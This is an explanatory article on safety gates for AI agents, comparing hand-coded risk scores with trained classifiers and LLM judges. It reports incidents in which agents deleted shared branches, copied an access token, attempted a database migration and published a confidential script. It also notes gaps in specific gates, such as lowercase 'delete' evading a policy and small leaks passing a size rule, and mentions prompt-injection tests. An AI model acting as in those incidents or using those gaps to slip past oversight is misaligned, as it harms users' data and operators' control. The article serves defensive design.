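# Hand-coded risk scores and trained classifiers for deciding which automated actions need review

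## What a gate decides and how an action gets its score

A software agent is a program that carries out a task by taking steps in other computer systems. Most current agents combine a large language model, which writes text, code and commands, with tools that put the output into effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools for running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents. An action is one step an agent proposes, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a payment or a file deletion. A gate is a check that runs before the action and allows it, blocks it or escalates it (holds it for a person or a slower check).

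The gate needs a way to tell risky actions from harmless ones. It can use a hand-coded score, which is a risk number computed from features, weights and rules that people chose. It can also use a trained classifier, which is a model with parameters fitted to data. Many designers layer the two, so that fixed rules settle some actions and a classifier settles the others. The choice affects which dangerous actions get past the gate, how often it stops harmless work, and how people trace its mistakes.

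### Allowing, blocking and escalating

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) places the decision at the tool call, which it defines as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit information. A lookup therefore counts as well as a deletion, though their consequences differ.

A gate's decision can depend only on the information it receives. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source gate that receives each action as a record with seven fields: its type, the tool, a written description, the parameters, the raw command or web address, an optional session identifier and the time. The gate uses that record and the session history to produce a verdict, a risk level, a confidence level and an explanation. The verdict is allow, warn, block or review. Here, "warn" counts as allowing the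 action, because the action still runs, and "review" counts as escalation.

Blocking and escalating both stop an action, but they differ in what happens next. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until a higher authority answers, whether a human, an agent with more authority or an external workflow. Escalation therefore needs machinery to register the pending request, notify the right party and resume the work afterwards. Blocking needs less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated gate inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When this gate blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and a reason, then looks for a safer route. The gate escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

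### Why not review everything, or nothing

The most cautious policy is to show a person every action that could change something. Claude Code long worked this way by default, and users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands are safe, so high acceptance does not prove carelessness. The company therefore tested 1,053 paid participants by swapping one permission prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

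Those testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated gate. Engineers guarding their own systems may well do better. Still, the fall within a session is what we would expect if attention wears out. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3% of the prompts for single actions. A plan gives them more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that people do read requests that seem important enough.

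Many users instead turn permission checks off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way. Anthropic's log of internal incidents shows the danger. It describes cases in which agents deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to migrate a production database. In each case, the agent took initiative that the user had not intended.

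*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) presents the gate as a way out of this dilemma. Its gate first applies rules that forbid certain actions outright, then rules that approve low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a human. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong.

### Two kinds of error

Most gates reduce an action to a number and compare it with a threshold, the score at which the gate stops allowing actions automatically. Four outcomes are then possible. The invented counts below are for a gate that handles 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous.

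| | Safe action | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate allows it** | Correct: 9,751 | False negative: 10 |
| **Gate stops it** | False positive: 199 | Correct: 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of safe actions that the gate stops, here 199 of 9,950, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are dangerous, here 0.5%. Because there are so many more safe actions than dangerous ones, five out of every six stops in the table are false alarms, even with a false positive rate of 2%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through, so the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

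Dangerous actions are probably rare in real use too, though nobody has a firm number. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible and that the vast majority were low-risk. Irreversibility is an imperfect measure of danger, because an email to a customer counts as irreversible but usually does no harm, while a leak may begin with a step that looks easy to undo. Claude rated the calls, and the researchers could not tell how many of the actions were simulated.

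### A hand-coded score at work

To build a score, a designer picks features of an action and gives each a weight. Surapani and colleagues suggest five groups of features: the kind of operation, the sensitivity of the resource, the influence of untrusted content, the chain of delegated permission behind the request, and departures from usual behaviour. They keep absolute prohibitions out of the score. If a policy forbids sending personal data outside the company without approval, no score should override it.

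This example uses an invented points table, and a working one would be much longer. An action gets 40 points if it is irreversible, 30 if it affects a production system (one that real users depend on), 25 if it reaches outside the project, and 25 if it touches credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). The points add up, and the total drops by 20 if the user named the exact target. The gate escalates any action that scores 50 or more.

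| Proposed action | Features present | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete remote branches after the request "clean up old branches" | Irreversible, outside project | 40 + 25 = 65 | Escalate |
| Push to a branch the user named | Outside project, exact target named | 25 − 20 = 5 | Allow |
| Post a confidential script to a public site | Outside project | 25 | Allow |

The first and third rows follow cases that Anthropic adapted from its incident log. A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code, and a remote branch sits on a shared server. In the original branch deletion case, the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so escalation is the right result. The push in the second row sends work to a place the user specified, and the gate correctly lets it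 through.

In the third case, an agent wanted to share a script for debugging and wrote a command to publish it on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code snippets. The points table doesn't flag the command, which is a false negative. The table's designer took "irreversible" to mean destroying data, so publishing a post that can be taken down doesn't count, even if a stranger has already copied it. The table also assigns no points for confidential material or a public destination.

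Lowering the threshold to 25 would catch the script, but it would also stop the agent every time it looked up a page of public documentation. Looking up a page also reaches outside the project and has no other feature in the table, so it gets the same score as the script, and no threshold can separate them.

### Letting data set the weights

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that can use the same five features and take their weights from past cases. Each feature x equals 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present, together with a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability p that the action is dangerous:

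z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To fit the weights, someone first labels a set of past actions as safe or dangerous. An algorithm then searches for the values that minimise the logistic loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the label each action was given. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fit gives a constant of −3.0 and weights of 1.5 for irreversible, 2.2 for outside the project, 1.9 for credentials, 1.2 for production and −2.6 for a named target. Raising e to a weight gives the factor by which that feature multiplies the odds of danger, so irreversibility multiplies them by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

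The branch deletion then has z = 0.7 and a probability of 67%. The push comes out at 3% and the script at 31%. A gate that stopped everything above 30% would now catch the script, because the fitted weight for reaching outside the project is (in this invented case) higher than the one the designer chose. But it would also stop the documentation lookup, which has the same features as the script and so the same 31%. Fitting can improve only the weights, so telling these two actions apart requires another feature or a model that works from the text of the command itself.

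The two methods are similar in form. Subtracting a constant from the points total and dividing by another constant gives the log-odds in a logistic regression whose weights people chose. The hand-coded version comes with no evidence that the resulting probability p matches how often such actions turn out to be dangerous, a property called calibration. A fitted model also has to be tested for calibration.

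### From rule lists to language-model judges

The simplest gate is a rule list, in which a single matching condition can decide the outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one that escalates an action if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if it is on a list of irreversible actions, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. No condition can offset another, so a deletion on the irreversible list escalates even when the user named the exact file. Yang's gate has 170 rules and 42 text patterns, takes the more severe of two risk readings, and can pass ambiguous cases to a language model.

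Points tables let features add up or cancel out, and medicine has used them for decades. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces CHADS₂, a stroke risk score for which a panel of experts chose the items and points. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack. The stroke risk is 1.9% for a total of 0 and 18.2% for a total of 6.

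For agents, *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) takes a weighted average of risk scores across dimensions such as privacy and fairness and scales it from 0 to 100. Its sample thresholds approve an action automatically below 30 and escalate it to a human above 60, with various safeguards in between. Unlike a sum, an average can hide one severe risk among many mild ones, so AURA also reports how unevenly the risk is spread and recommends a targeted review when the average is low but the risk is very uneven. The arithmetic is open to inspection, but a language model supplies the scores, so AURA combines hand-coded and learned scoring.

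A points table can also be built from data. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) write in *FasterRisk* that people have traditionally built such tables either from expert knowledge alone or by rounding the weights of a logistic regression. In one of their examples, rounding turns weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which discards half the features and gives the strongest the same weight as the next two. Their algorithm searches directly for good whole-number weights, by default between −5 and 5. One resulting table, for breast lesions, gives 4 points for an irregular shape and −5 for a well-defined margin, and a total of 4 means a 64.8% risk of malignancy.

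Other classifiers, such as a deep neural network trained on thousands of labelled actions, are not readable in this way. An LLM judge is a special case, in which a general language model receives written criteria and rates the action against them. The final check in Claude Code's auto mode is an LLM judge. Its instructions contain more than twenty default rules for what to block, along with exceptions, and it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It can therefore use information that the five-feature table left out, such as where the script was going and what the user had asked for. Anthropic lists the Gist case among those the gate is designed to block, because the user may consider the contents confidential.

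### Who set the weights, and who can read them

Scores in this range differ in where their rules and weights came from and in whether a person can follow the calculation. These distinctions are separate, so a score can be hand-written but opaque, or learned but readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) offers a strict test of whether a person can follow the calculation, which is whether someone could take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time.

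A model learned from data can look like one written by hand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) presents three rules for predicting rearrest, which an algorithm extracted from data and which use only age and past crimes. She remarks that they look like a rule of thumb someone might have made up without data. By her account, they are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in American courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

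Hand-written systems can fail the same test. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and a gate with 170 interacting rules may be one such list, even if each rule makes sense by itself. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it proprietary. Even a short learned rule does not always give the true reason for a decision. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites work showing that a path through a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) can include any number of conditions that were unnecessary for the outcome.

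An LLM judge is partly hand-coded and partly trained, since people wrote its criteria in plain English and billions of fitted parameters determine how it applies them. Wanting a readable gate is not by itself a reason to set weights by hand, because a team with enough labelled actions could fit the five numbers in the invented table above and still print them on a card.

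## The case for hand-coded scores

People who favour hand-coded gates cite several advantages besides readability. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same action. It needs no labelled incidents, so a team can switch it on before anything has gone wrong. It runs in milliseconds or less, engineers can test it before deployment, and it can forbid an action outright.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, support this case with an experiment on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error. In the experiment, 78% of the failures observed with a small model were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported a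 problem.

They then added four short checks. Each one reads the proposed call and the booking database and returns "allow" or "reject", without using a model. GPT-4o mini completed 29.6% of the tasks without the checks and 42.0% with them, and a repeat with fresh random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that run. Some of the gain may come from the reason attached to each rejection, which tells the agent what to try instead. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy rules out. The cancellation check looks up the booking and ignores what the customer says. Agents with the checks solved this task in all 16 attempts, and agents without them solved it in at most one of 16.

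An audit of the individual rules produced less favorable results. The cancellation rule stopped 161 calls and was right every time. A baggage rule was as consistent as promised, but it was right about only two of the 42 calls it stopped.

Simple trained models share some of the advantages claimed for hand-coded scores. A logistic regression with frozen weights gives the same output for the same input and takes no longer to compute than a points table, so consistency and speed are mainly advantages over LLM judges. The more distinctive advantages of hand-coded gates are that they don't need labelled incidents and can guarantee a prohibition.

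### Forbidding an action outright

In a points table, enough reassuring features can offset any alarming one. A trained classifier has a similar weakness, because doing well on test cases doesn't guarantee that it will judge the next command correctly. Someone who wants an action never to happen needs a rule that nothing can outweigh. Reddy and colleagues say that a better model may attempt forbidden changes less often, while a correct rule blocks the known forbidden change whenever it applies.

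*ClawGuard* (2026) describes a security framework that combines such rules. It has lists of forbidden and permitted patterns for commands, file paths and network destinations. If something matches both lists, the framework forbids it. If a tool call has several parts, the most restrictive verdict applies to the whole call, so a command that sends a permitted file to a forbidden address doesn't run.

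The guarantee holds only if someone can state the prohibition in terms a program can check. A program can use the database to check "Never cancel a flight the customer has already flown," but it has no such way to check "Never share anything the user would consider confidential." Every action must also pass through the gate, which security engineers call complete mediation. Even then, a rule about single actions may miss harm that builds up. A ban on payments above $1,000, for example, permits ten payments of $900. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such accumulated effects one of the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

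This argument supports fixed rules but offers little support for weighted scores, because a team can apply the same prohibition before running a trained classifier. The case for hand-coded scores therefore also has to cover the many actions that no one wants to ban completely.

### Choosing features and weights

The source code of Kintsugi, a program that checks shell commands before they run, contains a complete hand-coded score. Other rules first sort each command into one of three classes, which start at 5 points (safe), 45 (ambiguous) and 95 (catastrophic). The program then adds points for any of 15 pieces of text that suggest danger, such as 10 for "sudo" (run with administrator rights), 20 for "destroy" and 20 for "prod" (short for production), up to a maximum score of 100. According to a comment in the code, the calculation takes less than a microsecond. The program uses the score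 only for ambiguous commands, because the class alone determines how it handles the others.

The code comes with four tests that engineers can run before release. One checks that listing the files in a folder scores below 20, and another checks that a forced deployment to production scores higher than an ordinary build. Both should pass, but tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, and the second misses that some features are counted twice. The word "production" contains "prod", so it adds 40 points instead of 20, and "--force" contains "-f", which adds another 8. The forced deployment therefore scores the maximum of 100 instead of 84. A harmless script called "reproduce.sh" also gets 20 points because its name contains "prod".

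Weights also depend on what the designer wants to catch. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) scores "skills", which are packages that add abilities to an agent. An LLM judge rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five factors, and a hand-written formula combines the ratings:

score = (2 × instruction risk + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × reach of damage + 2 × chaining with other skills) / 2.7

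The score runs from 0 to 10, with "suspicious" starting at 4 and "malicious" at 7. Irreversibility gets a lower weight because it makes an attack worse without being a means of attack. That makes sense for finding malicious packages, but a skill with the highest irreversibility rating and zeros elsewhere scores 1.7 and counts as benign. A gate meant to catch an honest agent's accidents would need to give irreversibility one of the highest weights.

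### Average, maximum or noisy-OR

Once each factor has a score, the designer has to combine the scores. Suppose an agent proposes to publish a company's customer list on a public web page. The gate rates five equally weighted factors from 0 to 100: exposure of confidential data, destruction of data, disruption of a service, financial cost and use of unusual permissions. Exposure scores 100. The action deletes nothing, interrupts no service, buys nothing and uses no unusual permissions, so the other four factors score 0.

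A weighted average multiplies each factor by its share of the weight and adds the results, which gives 20. The maximum takes the worst factor, which gives 100. A third method, called noisy-OR, treats each factor as a separate possible cause of harm and calculates the chance that at least one of them causes it:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)(1 − r₅)

Each r is a factor's risk written as a fraction, so a score of 20 becomes 0.2. The table compares the customer list with an action that has a mild risk on every factor.

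| Proposed action | Five factor scores | Average | Maximum | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the customer list | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Make a change with five mild risks | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |

Averaging rates these two actions as equally risky. Satta Chiris and Mishra give a sample threshold of 30 for automatic approval, so the customer list, with an average of 20, would go out unless their separate measure of unevenness flagged it.

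The maximum catches the customer list, but it ignores how small risks add up. One mistaken rating of 100 also stops the action, so the gate raises false alarms at least as often as its least reliable factor. Noisy-OR does add up small risks, but it assumes that the factors are independent. If two of them measure the same thing, as "prod" and "production" do, it counts the danger twice. The score also rises as designers add factors, and twenty factors at 5% each give a combined risk of 64%.

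Plain addition has the same problem with long lists. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which scores whole agents by the tools they can use, assigns 0.5 points to a tool that only reads internal data and 5 to one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer. If the score just adds these points, sixty read-only tools count for 30 points, the same as six tools that can send money. The paper calls this the dominance problem and caps what the tools can contribute to the score.

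### A floor that the average cannot hide

A designer can keep the average and still protect against one severe risk by setting a separate limit on the most important factor. The Amazon Web Services post *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that does this. It scores each agent on its last 50 actions and uses the total to decide how much the agent may do. Accuracy counts for 25%, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. An agent with 40 points or fewer can only read and list information. An agent with 41 to 70 points can also write, with human approval for high-risk actions. At 71 points, an agent is considered "trusted" and can execute and modify things. Above 90, it has full access, with review only afterwards.

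An agent that scored 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would average 80, which would make it a trusted agent. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it loses permissions immediately, whatever its average. Operators' objections also limit the safety score, so if they reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score can't exceed 70. That cap would lower an otherwise perfect agent's average only to 94, which still gives it full access. The protection comes from the safety minimum, and AWS doesn't publish a figure for it.

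For single actions, the same idea gives a gate that stops an action if the average reaches the general threshold or if any critical factor reaches its own limit. With a limit of 80 on exposure of confidential data, the gate stops the customer list and lets the action with five mild risks through. The designer still has to decide which factors are critical. If every factor gets a strict limit, the gate behaves much like one that uses the maximum score, and stops as many harmless actions. AWS also keeps absolute prohibitions outside the score.

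### Why rough weights can work

Nearly all the weights above came from someone's judgement rather than from data. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the choice of weights often matters less than people expect. Dawes called a linear model (a weighted sum, like a points table) "proper" if a statistical method chose its weights to give the best predictions, and "improper" if its weights came from intuition, were all equal, or were even random.

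He compared these models on several datasets. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The random models gave each predictor's weight the correct sign but a random size. The last column shows how well fitted weights predicted cases that were not used to fit them.

| Outcome predicted | Data | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
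|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | .33 and .37 (two groups) | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 measures | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time. They also did better than fitted weights on both sets of student data, but clearly worse on the data from psychiatric patients.

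Two things explain the pattern. First, predictions change little when the weights move moderately away from their best values, which Dawes called a "flat maximum". If X and Y are uncorrelated, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80. Second, weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect accidents of the data. Dawes estimated that fitted weights start to do better than hand-set ones at about 15 or 20 cases per predictor. The study of grades had nine students per measure, and the psychiatric study had 78 patients per score.

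Later summaries can omit this condition. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary that equal weights are likely to be just as accurate on new cases as a fitted regression. Dawes's own psychiatric data contradict that as a general claim.

A small recent check shows a similar insensitivity to weights in AI risk scoring. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) rates models on their tendency to copy themselves, using one measure of frequency and one of severity. Changing the weight on severity from 0.7 to 0.5 moved one model's score from 0.68 to 0.59, but the same models remained high-risk and low-risk. This shows that the weightings agree with each other, but not whether any of them predicts harm.

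### Do Dawes's conditions hold for agent actions?

Dawes's result depends on more than a small sample. The designer must pick the right predictors, know whether each one rises or falls with the outcome, and put them on comparable scales. Once the predictors are coded in the right direction, a higher value of each must also mean a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others. Dawes thought people were good at choosing and coding predictors but bad at combining them, so he used arithmetic for that step.

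Many teams do have too little data. If we apply Dawes's ratio to dangerous actions, which are the scarce ones, five features call for 75 to 100 dangerous examples. At the 0.5% base rate in the invented table earlier, a team would have to label 15,000 to 20,000 actions to find that many. A new deployment has far fewer, though a company with a million logged tool calls might have enough. Dawes also recommended rough weights where nobody can measure the outcome, which is true of some harms. For example, a company may never learn who copied a document during the hour it was public.

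It is usually clear whether a feature raises or lowers risk, but the direction can change with context. Encrypting a confidential file before uploading it lowers the risk, while encrypting a shared folder in place, with a key that nobody else has, may destroy everyone's access to it. A fixed weight for "encrypts data" will be wrong in one of these cases.

A score that adds up features can be accurate even when the features interact. In one study that Dawes included, experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Adding the three measures with equal weights still produced a correlation of .97 with the true values, because the value rose with each measure.

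However, adding up scores for an agent's separate actions can't always capture how those actions interact. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in its hand-set additive score, which runs from 0 to 1. Sending something outside the organisation scores 0.37. The score rises to 0.63 if the agent has also read private data unrelated to the message, and to 0.99 if the private data reaches the message. The last two cases both contain a private read and an outside send, so no weights on those two features can separate them. *G-CARB* therefore needs a feature for the connection itself, which has the largest weight in its table, at 0.52.

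The gate finds that connection by matching identifiers or exact text between earlier records and the new action. In a test on purpose-built leaks, Yu and colleagues removed both kinds of evidence while keeping the thresholds fixed, and harm returned to its level without the gate. They acknowledge that a paraphrase could also escape the matching in real use.

They also prove that when a harmful history and a harmless one produce the same scores, the gate must let both through at the same rate, q. If a share p of these cases is harmful, harm occurs in p × q of them. Suppose p is 20% and the operator will accept harm in no more than 5% of cases. Then q can be at most 25%, so the gate has to stop at least three quarters of the harmless actions. The confidential script and the documentation lookup in the earlier points table have this problem. Yang says text patterns have it too, because a pattern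 that matches a malicious command also matches its harmless counterpart.

Dawes's problems also differ from a gate's because most of the decisions he had in mind meant choosing the best from a set, such as the strongest applicants for a fixed number of places, while a gate usually has to judge each action alone, against a threshold. When critics complained that correlation ignores how much harm different mistakes do, he replied that most of his decisions were choices of this kind and that correlation is a good measure of ranking. His reply does apply to a team that can review, say, a hundred actions a day and wants the riskiest hundred.

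Dawes's argument is good support for hand-coded scores when a team has little data and a sound list of features. It justifies using rough weights but not leaving out a feature, which is probably the more serious fault in a gate for agent actions.

### A pattern-based gate in testing

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports test results for a gate built from hand-written patterns. The gate extracts all the text from a tool call, including deeply nested text, and checks it against 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, access to sensitive files and leaks of personal data. It then applies the operator's policies. It blocks calls that violate a policy and holds calls rated high-risk for a person, who has five minutes to answer.

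The gate stopped all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds a language model typically takes to respond. The gate also passed 116 smaller tests of its parts.

These are good results for a system that needed no training data, but the attack test is small. A perfect score on 48 randomly sampled attacks would still be compatible with a false negative rate of up to about 6%, and these attacks weren't randomly sampled. Yuan and colleagues assembled them from documented techniques, which someone writing the patterns would also study. The 500 harmless calls give a firmer estimate, with a false positive rate plausibly between about 0.4% and 2.6%, if those calls resemble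 the ones a real deployment would handle.

Readers can see from the patterns where an attack or an accident might get through. The pattern for data leaks matches transfers of more than 5 kilobytes to an outside address, so a short confidential script would not trigger it. A sample policy in the paper's appendix blocks database commands such as "DELETE" and "DROP", but only in capital letters. Databases generally accept these commands in lower case, so "delete from users" would pass that policy, though another check might stop it. An engineer could fix the capital letters in a minute, but there is no such quick fix for confidential material that has no telltale size or wording. Yuan and colleagues say their rules may miss new variants of attacks, and they propose replacing the patterns with a model that learns normal behaviour.

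## The case for trained classifiers

People who favour trained classifiers argue that you can rarely tell from a command's text alone whether it is dangerous. Deleting a folder called "output" is routine if a program can recreate the files, but a serious loss if the folder holds the only copy of a month's measurements. The user's request also matters. An agent can empty a test database if the user told it to, but not if the user only asked why the database was slow.

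Supporters of trained classifiers argue that no list of rules can cover every way of writing the same action. An agent can delete a folder with the usual delete command, with a search command that deletes whatever it finds, or with a short Python script, and a rule list needs a pattern for each. A classifier trained on many examples can learn what they have in common, so it may recognise a version that nobody listed.

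*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether text or actions are safe. The researchers trained the guard on only two sources of risk: malicious requests from users, and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). It then judged 74.9% of cases correctly on six other sources of risk, compared with 49.6% before training and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight sources. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to risks that were not in its training data. However, the training and test cases share the same scheme of tools and risk types, so risks outside that scheme may be harder to judge.

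Even the best model cannot detect that "output" holds the only copy if nothing in the request or the agent's earlier steps shows it.

### A small model fitted to labelled actions

The simplest trained gate is the logistic regression described earlier, which turns a few measurements of an action into a probability that the action is dangerous. The team fits its weights on most of the labelled cases and tests them on the rest.

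Someone still has to think of the measurements. A linear probe avoids this by using a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect conversations that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe is also a logistic regression, with the activations as its features, and gives a probability of harm at each token (a word or part of a word).

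The labels came from a larger classifier and applied to whole conversations. A conversation that turned harmful only at the end could therefore train the probe to flag a harmless opening. To prevent this, the researchers made training depend mostly on the points where the probe most strongly predicted harm. They also averaged its readings over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a refusal.

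The probe adds almost no computation, because the main model has already computed the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model. An agent's tool calls are also text that a language model produces, so a probe could in principle score actions too. It would need labelled actions for training and access to the agent's activations, which companies that use another company's model over the internet usually don't have.

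### Fine-tuning a language model as a guard

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of one task. The model has already learned a lot about what shell commands do, so it needs fewer examples than a model trained from scratch.

Llama Guard, an early example that Meta first released in 2023, is a small language model fine-tuned to sort users' messages and a chatbot's answers into categories of harmful content. Yang objects that it moderates text without accounting for what an action does. Its classification of a command that erases a whole disk depends on the words around the command, but the important fact is that nobody can undo the erasure.

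Zheng and colleagues measured how well such text guards judge single actions using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of unsafe actions a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a test where the danger comes from instructions planted in outside data, Llama Guard 3 scored 26 and Qwen3Guard, a text guard from 2025, scored 0, catching essentially no unsafe actions. On a test built around harmful requests, they scored 82 and 77. Guards trained on harmful talk apparently can detect harmful requests but miss harmful actions during innocent tasks.

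Newer guards receive more context about what the agent is doing. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes one that reads the user's request, the agent's previous steps and the proposed tool call. It writes a short analysis, then outputs whether the request is harmful, whether the action is linked to a third-party attack, and how safe the action is on a three-level scale. These outputs let a reviewer tell a malicious user from a hijacked agent.

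StepGuard receives similar information and outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe, with the type of risk. Its makers generated its training examples automatically:

1. A program picks a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm and a set of tools.
2. A language model plans a task with one unsafe step, and a simulator plays it out.
3. The program keeps everything before the unsafe step and generates two safe endings. In one the agent declines to take the step, and in the other it notices the danger and finishes the task another way.
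4. The program adds a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools.
5. Fixed rules check the format, and another language model checks that the scenario is realistic and that the danger begins where the label puts it.

The safe and unsafe versions share a beginning, so the guard can't tell them apart by topic or setting. The harmless task keeps the guard from treating a tool as dangerous in itself. Including such tasks raised the F1 score on one test from 69.2 to 75.2.

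After training on 3,000 examples, the guard was too strict. It recognised 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then trained it further by rewarding correct answers, with more weight on whichever group it was classifying less accurately. After this, it recognised 86.4% of unsafe cases and 78.4% of safe ones. It still wrongly flagged about 22% of safe cases, which would make most agents too frustrating to use.

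Everyday actions are probably easier to judge than benchmark cases. When the researchers tested the finished guard with a working agent on two sets of tasks, it cut successful attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The guard did worse on a third set, where the agent's score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks it completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

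Wrongly stopping an action does less harm if the agent can recover. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a design that sends the guard's comments back to the agent, which then either refuses the task or proposes a safer tool call.

According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), current guards cover less than users need because they check for forbidden actions and miss required actions that the agent has skipped. Suppose a user asks an agent to back up a database and then upgrade it. If the agent skips the backup, the upgrade still looks like an ordinary step that the user requested. A guard with the full history could detect the omission, but only if its training examples included omissions.

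### An LLM judge with a written policy

A team that uses an LLM judge only has to write the criteria, without training a model. OpenAI released two models, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), that it fine-tuned to classify text under whatever policy a developer supplies at the time of use. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows one way to run them, with the policy as the model's standing instructions. The model reasons about the text, then ends its reply with "violation" or "safe". The developer can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy.

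OpenAI designed these models for messages and conversations, so a team using them to check actions would have to write out each tool call as text and test the results. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better than these models on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time the models need can make it impractical to check everything.

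*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM judge for actions. The system is a Microsoft research prototype in which agents browse the web, write code and handle files under a user's supervision. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling a page. The judge handles the "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button.

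The judge receives the proposed action and the session history, and outputs only "yes" or "no". Its instructions are to check whether the action could affect safety, security, data, privacy or other people, or cause changes that are hard to undo. In the examples they give, submitting a form or making a purchase needs approval, while an ordinary web search doesn't. If the judge is unsure, it should require approval.

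Mozannar and colleagues tried the system on 24 attacks, including fake login pages and instructions hidden in websites, and none succeeded. But the agents also worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without the user's passwords or files, so the result doesn't show how good the judge is. In one test, an agent asked to reveal the system's settings printed them, and the attack failed only because the sandbox contained no secret keys.

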